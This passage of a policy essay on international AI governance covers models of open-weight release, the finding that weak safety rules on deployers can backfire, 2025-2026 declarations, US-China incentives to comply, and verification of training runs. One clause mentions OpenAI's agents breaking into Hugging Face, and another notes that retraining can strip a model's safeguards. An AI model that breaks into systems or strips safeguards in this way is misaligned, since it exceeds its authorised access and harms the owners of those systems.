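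The American and Chinese governments also control different stages of a model's development and use. As Commey explains, American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. China's rules on public AI services apply to providers in China and give the Chinese government no power over copies abroad.

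### A model of who gains from release

Withholding a dangerous AI model to keep it from attackers can instead favour them if it delays defenders for longer, as Commey's formal model shows. Well-funded attackers may still get the ability by stealing a model, distilling one, or using a foreign release. A volunteer who maintains widely used software often cannot get it another way, so withholding may delay the volunteer longer than the attackers.

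Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated attackers have the means to seek other models that are good enough for the same task. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and public. Defenders are the many people and organisations who protect their own systems or other people's.

If the developer withholds the model, each group finds a substitute at a random time. A group that has not yet found one has the same chance of doing so each day. The group's rate λ sets that chance, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey uses λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and λ<sub>D</sub> = 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

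Without release, the probability that a group still has no substitute at time *t* is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Release gives everyone access at once, so it makes a difference at time *t* only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute. If the model adds *q* to a group's capability, release raises the group's expected capability at that time by *q*e<sup>−λt</sup>.

After one year, this is about 0.39*q* for sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for defenders, if the model is equally useful to both:

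| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* |

Release adds more for defenders at every date because they are slower to find substitutes. If attackers were slower, release would add more for them. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, so after a year release adds 0.82*q* for attackers and 0.22*q* for defenders.

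Which side gains more can also depend on how useful the model is to each. With the original rates, attackers gain more after one year if the model is at least about 28% more useful to them than to defenders. In Commey's baseline it is about 16% more useful to attackers, so defenders still gain slightly more, 0.47 against 0.43. Nobody has measured this difference in usefulness, and a modest increase in it would put attackers ahead.

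### What can reverse the ranking

Even when defenders gain more capability than sophisticated attackers, release may still do more harm than good, partly because of opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other way to get a substitute, so their rate of obtaining one is close to zero and release adds nearly all of *q* to their capability, twice what defenders gain after a year.

How much this matters depends on how much harm each group prevents or causes with its capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated attackers cause, and that opportunistic attackers cause a tenth as much per unit. After one year, release then adds 0.50*q* of protection and 0.49*q* of harm (0.39*q* from sophisticated attackers and 0.10*q* from opportunistic ones). If opportunistic attackers instead cause a fifth as much harm per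 unit, release does more harm than good.

The risk of irreversible losses also counts against publishing, because nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Commey subtracts a separate penalty for this, which is larger for weights with few safeguards. Withholding the weights can also do lasting harm, for example if a provider suffers a break-in or a government abuses its control over access.

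Defenders may also fail to use a model to protect people, because someone has to check each proposed repair, distribute it and persuade users to install it. Commey calls the breadth of this work defensive reach. A model that finds flaws in the software of Kenyan clinics protects patients only if somebody repairs that software. Limited defensive reach can therefore leave attackers ahead even when everyone receives the weights on the same day.

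A developer can try to give defenders a head start by sharing a model with them privately before publishing it. In Commey's model, this succeeds if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before publication and before attackers find a substitute. At the baseline rates, the chance of success is about 70% with a one-year head start but only about 7% with eleven days, the time between K3's launch and its publication. Moonshot did not intend those eleven days as a head start for defenders, since anyone could use the hosted model from launch.

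Commey then compares four policies, taking all these costs and benefits together:

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of 2,048 test cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with few safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% |

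The first two are nearly tied at the baseline. The best head start there is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it should not guide a real decision. The shares in the last column depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of values, controlled access is best in 32.3% of cases and immediate publication with safeguards in 33.4%.

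Skilled users can remove safeguards, but safeguards may still deter people who do not know how to remove them. In the model, this is why publication with safeguards usually does better than publication with few. Commey did not estimate the model's rates from data, and says that existing evidence is not enough to determine them. The lag between closed and open models is a poor substitute for these rates, because attackers may steal a closed model before anyone publishes a similar open one, and defenders may take a year to use what is already public.

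### From groups to states

Commey compares groups of users. The attackers can include a state, as in one case where a hostile state already has a substitute, but Commey does not compare what different countries gain or lose. Using Commey's model to do so is an interpretation that requires extra assumptions.

One assumption is that rich states find substitutes for a withheld model faster than poor states do. A large intelligence service can steal a model or pay for a copy, while a clinic in Nairobi cannot. On that assumption, if the United States withheld a model, it would delay Kenyan defenders longer than it would delay a hostile government. Publishing the model would help the clinic most, but only if the clinic could run it. If the model needed 64 specialised chips, someone else would have to host it for the clinic.

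One state's release decisions can also change how quickly attackers get a substitute for a model that another state withholds. Commey counts foreign releases among the ways to get a substitute, and the rates for separate routes add up. If foreign open-weight releases added a route with an average wait of six months, each group's annual rate would rise by 2. If the United States then withheld a model, it would keep only about 0.05*q* from sophisticated attackers after a year, instead of 0.39*q*. After three months, it would still keep 0.48*q* from them.

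These numbers are invented, but they show why a state that acts alone in withholding a model may gain a delay of months but seldom years. Commey makes the same point about DeepSeek's R1, whose publication in January 2025 shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding a comparable model. If the two developer states agreed on when companies may publish weights, the delay could be longer for both attackers and defenders.

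Commey's planner counts everyone's gains and losses, but a national government may count mainly its own. Such a government could publish too freely, as the five-premise argument predicts, or withhold too much, because the lost benefit would have gone mostly to foreign defenders. The June order looks more like withholding too much.

Common rules on release would therefore need to cover withholding models as well as publishing them. They could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and governments to give notice and reasons before cutting off a hosted model that other countries use. They could also let trusted defenders abroad keep access during an emergency, as some American organisations did from 26 June. A treaty that only restricted publication would make deployer states more dependent on hosted models, which a government could still cut off overnight with another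 order like that of 12 June.

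## Whether rules on deployers alone make products safer

Leicht would have most states concentrate on their own use of AI, and outside the EU most binding duties already fall on deployers, platforms and public bodies. However, in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory to show that a weak rule on deployers can leave a product less safe than no rule at all.

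In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains the idea with an analogy to restaurants. If the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, a supplier can relax its own checks because it knows the restaurant will inspect the food later.

### The developer's and deployer's choices

The model has one developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and one deployer, which adapts it for a particular use. They act in this order:

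1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The developer brings the model to a safety level β<sub>0</sub>, or stays out.
3. The deployer raises safety to a final level β<sub>1</sub>, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, and the two companies share it.

If either company stays out, both get nothing. In the simplest version, from the paper's first draft, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Their payoffs are:

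- developer: δ*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²
- deployer: (1 − δ)*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> set how expensive safety is for each company. Revenue rises with safety because customers value it, and each company's cost rises with the square of its own contribution to safety. Neither payoff includes harm to outsiders, so a rule that raises both payoffs is good for the companies but not necessarily for everyone else.

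### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without rules, the deployer earns 0.5 per unit of safety and adds 0.25, the point beyond which extra safety would cost it more than it earns. The developer knows that the deployer will add 0.25 whatever the developer does, so it faces the same calculation and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

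Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the companies were already reaching. If the developer now invests nothing, the deployer has to reach 0.49 by itself. It will do so because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer gets half the revenue at no cost, a payoff of 0.245, which is more than it had before. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

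By the same reasoning, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, lowering final safety to the floor itself. If the developer invests nothing, a floor of θ gives it a payoff of 0.5θ, which exceeds 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. The deployer will meet the floor alone as long as 0.5θ − θ² is not negative, so up to 0.50. The loss of safety is greatest just above 0.375, at about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer invests as before and the rule has no effect.

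Other combinations of floors do better:

| Floors | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

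With floors on both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. Each wanted the other to do more, but they could not rely on an agreement, because the deployer moves last and would go back to adding 0.25 once the developer had contributed. The developer can foresee this. The two floors make the higher contributions binding. If both companies raise their contributions by ε, each gains 0.5ε − ε². This gain is largest at ε = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1. Beyond ε = 0.5, both companies would be better off with no rules.

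A strict safety floor on the deployer alone also makes the product safer. To reach a safety level of 1 without help, the deployer would have to spend more than it earns, so the developer must invest 0.29 to keep it in business. But the deployer is left with no profit, while the developer's payoff more than doubles. Above a floor of 2, no division of the work lets both companies cover their costs, so nobody makes the product.

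### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is not limited to the numbers in this example. If safety is the only variable, costs are quadratic and both companies get some of the revenue, there is always a floor on the deployer, below the unregulated level of safety, that makes the product less safe. There is also always a pair of slightly higher floors that raises safety and both companies' payoffs. The range of harmful floors narrows as the developer's share of revenue falls. In the example, the range is 0.475 to 0.50 if the developer gets only 10%.

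Renegotiating the revenue split does not raise final safety. In the paper's proof for the floor of 0.49, the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff after they hear about the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245 instead of nothing, but final safety is still 0.49.

The published version adds performance, meaning how well the product does its job, as a second thing to invest in. The results now depend on an interaction term, *c*<sub>αβ</sub>, which measures how far work on performance makes safety more expensive. Each company must satisfy this condition, where α stands for performance and β for safety:

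*c*<sub>αβ</sub> < min(√(*c*<sub>αα</sub>*c*<sub>ββ</sub>), *c*<sub>αα</sub>*r*<sub>β</sub>/*r*<sub>α</sub>, *c*<sub>ββ</sub>*r*<sub>α</sub>/*r*<sub>β</sub>)

The condition guarantees that both companies would invest in both attributes without any rules. If all the other parameters are 1, it only requires the interaction term to be below 1. Laufer and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, some weak floor on the deployer backfires. Their result that two floors can benefit everyone requires the size of the interaction term to be below the same limit, even when the term is negative. If safety and performance help each other very strongly, the market may already reward both enough.

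The published theorem places the harmful floor just below the developer's own unregulated investment, which seems to be a slip. In the worked example, that floor would be just under 0.25 and would change nothing. The result holds for a floor just below the unregulated *final* level.

Laufer and colleagues solved the game for 105,651 pairs of floors with revenue split equally, then solved another 49,686 games with different revenue shares and three ways of bargaining over them. Some floors backfired under all three, but only within a narrow range, and the losses of safety were modest. A wider range of floors benefited both companies. In the first draft's simulations, when only the deployer faced a floor, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer.

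Laufer and colleagues present these as results about what can happen, and none of the numbers come from real companies. Their real-world comparisons come from other industries. In one, journalists documented fatal crashes involving delivery firms that worked for Amazon under strict conditions, and Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. This shows a large company pushing responsibility onto smaller ones, but not that a rule on the contractors made the roads more dangerous.

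The effect does not appear in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where one developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. In that model, requiring a minimum level of safety from either the developer or the companies increases investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's quadratic costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

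The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. Tsoy's developer invests before it negotiates its fees, so it can charge more for a model that saves the agencies work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the split is fixed before the developer invests, so the developer gets nothing for making the deployer's job cheaper. A large bank that tests several models before negotiating a price is closer to Tsoy's agencies. A start-up that pays the list price is in a weaker position, although it can still switch to a safer supplier. Laufer and colleagues also expect competition between developers to reduce backfiring. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and without rules the developer may invest too little in preventing even everyday errors.

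### When the developer is abroad

Laufer and colleagues assume a single regulator who can set both floors, and they leave the case of several regulators to future research. A deployer state can set only the floor on deployers. Applying the worked example to this case requires a few more assumptions, and the market shares used here are invented.

Assume that the developer builds one model for all countries and pays for its safety once. The developer's total revenue is the same as before, and each deployer's revenue and costs are proportional to the size of its market. Without rules, safety is then 0.50 everywhere.

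Countries that provide half of the developer's revenue now set a floor of 0.49 for their deployers. A safer model now earns the developer more money only in the other countries, so it halves its investment in safety, to 0.125. Deployers under the rule make up the difference to reach 0.49. Deployers elsewhere add their usual 0.25, which brings safety there to 0.375. Safety therefore falls only from 0.5 to 0.49 in the countries with the rule, but by a quarter in the countries without it. In this example, most of the harm from a deployment rule falls abroad, whereas the fourth premise of the case for national deployment rules was that most effects of deployment stay at home.

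| Floor on deployers | Share of revenue it covers | Developer's investment | Safety under the rule | Safety elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | – | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.375 |
| 0.495 | 5% | 0.2375 | 0.495 | 0.4875 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.29 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0.2375 | No product | 0.4875 |

A weak rule is much less risky in a small country. If the rule covers a share *w* of the developer's revenue, it backfires only for floors between 0.5 − *w*/8 and 0.5. For a country that provides 5% of the revenue, that range is 0.494 to 0.5, and the loss of safety is tiny. Most deployer states provide less than 5% of any large American developer's revenue. The risk comes mainly from a weak rule in a big market such as the EU, or from similar weak rules in many small countries.

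Strict floors are riskier for a small country but can do more good. With a floor of 1, deployers in the 5% market can stay in business only if the developer invests at least 0.29. The developer prefers this to losing the market, and because it sells the same model everywhere, safety rises in other countries too. Once the floor passes about 1.18, the developer would rather lose the market, and local companies stop offering the product. For a country with 1% of the revenue, this happens at about 1.04. A small state would have to know the developer's costs quite accurately to set a floor strict enough to help without losing the product.

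A country that regulates only deployers would also have to accept that its own companies pay for most of the safety improvement. Under a floor of 1, local deployers make no profit, while the foreign developer earns slightly more than it did without the rule. This is awkward for governments that want their companies to adopt AI quickly.

When countries set different minimum safety levels, a strict minimum in some countries can also protect those with weaker ones. If half the market requires a safety level of 0.49 and the other half requires 1, the developer invests 0.29 to keep the stricter half. Safety in the half with the weaker rule is then 0.54, which is higher than it would be with no rules anywhere.

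These figures assume that the developer sells the same version in every country. If it can cheaply make a safer version for the strict country, other countries gain nothing. Small countries may also be worse off than the example suggests, because testing a product in Indonesian costs nearly as much for a small market as for a large one. The result does not apply to a developer that gives its weights away and takes no share of deployers' revenue, because it has no revenue to gain from a floor on deployers and so no reason to do more or less.

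A very modest rule on the developer would keep rules on deployers from backfiring in all these cases. If its home state or a treaty required the developer to invest the 0.25 it was already investing, no floor on deployers could push final safety below 0.50. The developer would be no worse off than without any rules, but it could no longer save money at the deployers' expense. American state laws do not clearly provide this minimum, because they mostly let a developer choose its own limits and then require it to follow them.

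### Passing the duty back by contract

Deployers could try to get the same protection through their contracts. In the single-market example with a floor of 1, a deployer could pay the developer to deliver a model with a safety level of 0.5. Not counting the payment, the deployer's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.25 and the developer's would fall from 0.41 to 0.25. Any payment between about 0.16 and 0.25 would leave both better off.

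The contract would have to specify how safe the model must be, because bargaining over revenue shares alone did not stop the rules from backfiring in the simulations. The deployer would also need a way to check what it had bought, and a court that could enforce the contract against a foreign company. A large bank might manage this, but a small company that accepts the developer's standard terms probably could not, and one that downloads free weights may have no one to negotiate with.

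Liability law could partly substitute for rules on developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the usual economic argument that if several companies can each reduce a harm, any that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. But it notes that the maker of a faulty model is hard to hold liable under product liability law, and that a contract can divide losses between deployer and developer but gives the injured person no claim. The EU has gone further than most jurisdictions. Its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to the makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

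A deployer state could copy that rule but would struggle to enforce it against a foreign developer. Its courts could more easily make the local deployer compensate the customer and leave the deployer to recover the money from the developer. If the deployer cannot recover it, the developer has no more reason to invest in safety than before. In Tsoy's model, however, making the developer liable for accidents leads to similar results, presumably because the fees the companies negotiate already reflect the cost of accidents.

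### Different kinds of safety

Laufer and colleagues represent safety by a single number, so in their model a unit of work by the deployer can always replace a unit by the developer. In practice, the deployer's work is a less complete substitute. Laufer gives the example of a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries against real cases and have people review them, but it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise points out that nobody in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system.

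Rules on deployers are therefore most likely to backfire where the developer and the deployer do similar work, such as filtering out abusive answers. If a hospital's supplier must install its own filter, the developer may spend less on training the model to avoid such answers. A rule on the accuracy of medical summaries gives the developer no such reason to neglect the risk of biological weapons, because the supplier's work does not address that risk, but the rule does not reduce the risk either.

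A purchasing rule like the one suggested for Kenya's hospitals could fill that gap. If deployers may buy only models that have passed a test for a danger deployers cannot remove, the developer cannot leave that danger for them to fix.

The model also assumes that a deployer can only add safety, but further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in their second draft (2025). Requiring deployers to retest an AI model after retraining it would catch some of this damage, which no rule on the original developer could do.

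## Whether the states that host developers would agree to common rules

A modest duty on developers would keep weak rules on deployers from backfiring, but it could be enforced only by the developer's home state or under a treaty that state had joined. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding international rule on how its companies develop frontier models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is a binding treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed it.

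### What governments signed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies on which Stauffacher's treaty would rely. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover the development and use of non-military AI, and neither can make rules. Even so, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the list of panel members in February 2026.

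Deployer states went further that September, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The leaders of Norway and Finland started a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By 21 September it had been signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

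Nearly all of this concerns development and release, in line with the five-premise argument. But a promise to explore something is easy to keep, and the states that could impose such rules on most frontier developers had not signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories as of 22 September.

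The White House instead chose an agreement with companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, accept outside audits, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

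The commitment now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

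In November, governments and companies signed a text together. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories of 9 November:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

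Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The signatory developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers models that a company never releases, which many national rules do not cover. The signatories also want a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of results, and better sharing of incident reports. Governments only "recognize the need" for clear law on liability for harm that crosses borders.

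The Paris text divides the rules differently from the five-premise argument. It describes frontier models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact, and companies promise to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. States would share testing methods, but each would keep the power to decide what a developer must do.

The United States and China have also reached agreements directly with each other. After a summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that there should be "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that, by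 Trump's account, they did not discuss what "minimum" meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is a rule on deployment, and the hardest kind for an outsider to check.

| Instrument | Who joined | United States and China | What it covers | Binding? |
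|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | Both are UN members, but the US opposed the panel's membership | Development and use, except military | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Neither at its launch | Mostly development and release | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Two states | Both | Communication after incidents | No published duties |
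| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The White House and six companies | US only | Development | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Neither | Development, internal use and incidents | No |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Two states | Both | Undefined guardrails, and military use | No |

Neither the United States nor China, the two developer states, signed the most detailed texts between governments, and their two agreements with each other contain very little. But support grew quickly among other states. Five governments signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, and 24 countries signed at least one of them within two months.

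### Why each developer state hesitates

A state that hosts developers benefits when its rival follows common rules, but is worse off for following them itself. Suppose, for illustration, that following the rules lowers a state's payoff by 2, even after counting the safety its own people gain. The rival's compliance raises the state's payoff by 3, because the rival builds fewer dangerous models and advances more slowly. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

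| Illustration | China follows the rules | China ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| **US follows the rules** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **US ignores them** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If China follows the rules, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by ignoring them and 1 by following them. If China ignores them, the United States gets 0 by also ignoring them and −2 by following them alone. The United States therefore does better by ignoring the rules whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both end up with 0, although both would have had 1 if they had followed the rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a declaration does not change the payoffs.

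The United States may have more to lose than China from rules that slow everyone down, though, because the best public American models are about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight ones. If complying reduced the American payoff by 4 instead of 2, that payoff would be −1 when both states complied, which is worse than having no agreement. The United States would then refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty unless it were offered something worth more than 1 in return.

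The United States can also slow China without an agreement. It tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If chip controls already gave it 1 of the 3 it would gain from Chinese compliance, an agreement would add only 2, the same amount it would lose by following the rules under the original figures. Relaxing the controls could be a good offer to China, but the United States would have to give up some of what it already had.

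These differences fit what the presidents said in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. The state that is behind has more to gain from a common limit. But Xi loses nothing by calling for an agreement he expects Trump to reject, so his speech is weak evidence that China would accept inspections. Trump may simply dislike regulation in general, since he also opposes federal AI legislation at home.

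Deployer states have an easier choice because they have few frontier developers to restrain and gain if both developer states follow the rules. But they worry that safety rules could restrict their access to AI, and the leaders who signed the Call want to deal with the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits. Stauffacher's bargain would address this concern.

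They could also change the payoffs by making access to their markets depend on compliance. In the first table, a loss of more than 2 for ignoring the rules would make compliance the better choice for each developer state, whatever the other did. But a state such as Germany or Kenya would have to be willing to refuse models that its own companies and hospitals want.

### What could make compliance worthwhile

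The United States and China will deal with each other every year, so each has a reason to protect a working agreement. Suppose both follow the rules until one catches the other breaking them, and then the agreement ends for good. Let *p* be the yearly chance of catching a violation, and δ the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

A state that breaks the rules for a year gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If its rival catches it, it loses 1 in every later year, and those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Compliance therefore pays if

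*p* × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ.

| Weight on next year's payoff (δ) | Lowest yearly chance of detection that is enough |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 86% |
| 0.6 | No chance is high enough |

The threat of ending an agreement can keep patient governments in compliance even when verification is quite poor, but it can't hold impatient ones, even if inspectors catch every violation. A government may be impatient because it faces an election, or because it believes that a short lead in AI could become permanent. In the second case, it may never regret breaking the agreement. AI that speeds up its own development would make this belief more plausible, so governments would be most likely to break the agreement when AI was most dangerous.

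The formula leaves out false alarms, which also matter. If a detector often mistook ordinary data centres for secret training sites, agreements would end even though both sides had kept them.

Fear of a shared disaster changes the problem in a different way. Suppose that if either state ignores the rules, the chance of a catastrophe rises enough to cost each of them 3 on average:

| Illustration with a shared disaster | China follows the rules | China ignores them |
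|---|---|---|
| **US follows the rules** | 1, 1 | −5, 0 |
| **US ignores them** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Now the United States wants to follow the rules if China does, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. But if China ignores them, the disaster may happen anyway, and the United States would rather not also fall behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither state wants to cheat if the other complies, but each needs to be confident that the other will comply.

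With these numbers, the United States should comply if it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to comply. For an expected loss of *L*, the required chance is 2/*L*, so a loss of 10 lowers it to 20%. Inspectors would mostly reassure each government that the other was complying, and each would have a reason to invite them. If each state that ignored the rules added a separate expected loss of more than 2 to both states, complying would be the better choice even without inspectors.

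Much therefore depends on what Trump and Xi believe. Trump told NBC that they both had a strong interest in superintelligence, and the incident channel suggests that they take some accidents seriously. But on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress superintelligence. He does not seem to think the second table describes his situation.

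### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty on development would need evidence about training runs, test results and security. Training runs are the easiest to detect because the largest ones need so much equipment. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. For example, it could use 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling. Fewer chips would be needed with newer models, but a government would still have trouble hiding such a site from satellites, electricity companies and chip suppliers.

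What the chips are doing is much harder to establish. From outside, a data centre that trains a new model looks a lot like one that answers customers' requests. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
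3. An inspector picks chips at random, compares their fingerprints with the declared runs, and repeats small parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.

The inspector would not need to examine many chips. If 1% had taken part in an undeclared run and saved usable fingerprints, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. A sample of 26 would have a 23% chance, which is enough for the patient governments in the earlier table.

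But the sample is useless if the secret run is in a building the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore also wanted states to keep track of chips from the factory onwards. Measuring how quickly a chip responds can help show where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip that can prove its identity answers a server within 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 500 kilometres of the server.

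Little of this is in use. The fingerprints Shavit proposes would require changes to the software inside the chips, and a state with its own chip industry could build chips without those changes.

Test results are easier to check, at least for released models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability without any agreement with China. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can repeat the tests and use a hash, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that everyone tested the same version. With a hosted model, outsiders have to trust that the company tested the version it now sells. Inspectors can't test an unreleased model without access to it.

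Security is probably the hardest subject to agree on. To judge whether a developer protects its weights well, an inspector has to learn how the protection works, and a thief could use the same information. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show this to the other's officials. Each could let auditors from its own country inspect its developers and send the other a short report, but the other would have to trust those auditors. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment are about to hire auditors, so the American half of this arrangement may soon exist in a basic form.

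| Subject | What outsiders can check now | What they cannot yet check without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Where the largest data centres are and roughly how much power they use | Which models they train and with how much computation |
| Test results | The abilities of published weights and, less thoroughly, of hosted models | The abilities of unreleased models |
| Security | Published policies | Whether the weights are safe from theft |
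| Incidents | Harm that a victim notices | Failures that stay inside the company |

An agreement that relied only on the middle column could require tests before developers publish weights, because a violation would soon become obvious. It could not yet enforce a limit on training.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point out that every text in the record is voluntary and that rivalry has continued alongside the summits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had already reported a growing gap. The incident channel and the talk of guardrails came after that briefing, but neither has closed the gap.

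American domestic politics is another obstacle. Duball expects the United States to keep a self-regulatory framework for large developers, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards self-regulation. A government that will not bind its companies by law has little to offer in a treaty, because it could not promise that they would comply.

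This is strong evidence against a general treaty on development in the next year or two, and Leicht also predicts that there will not be one. It is weaker evidence against narrower agreements. Most of it comes from one administration, whose position has moved a little. In February 2026 the American delegate in Delhi spoke against centralised control of AI, and by November the president was endorsing minimum guardrails with China.

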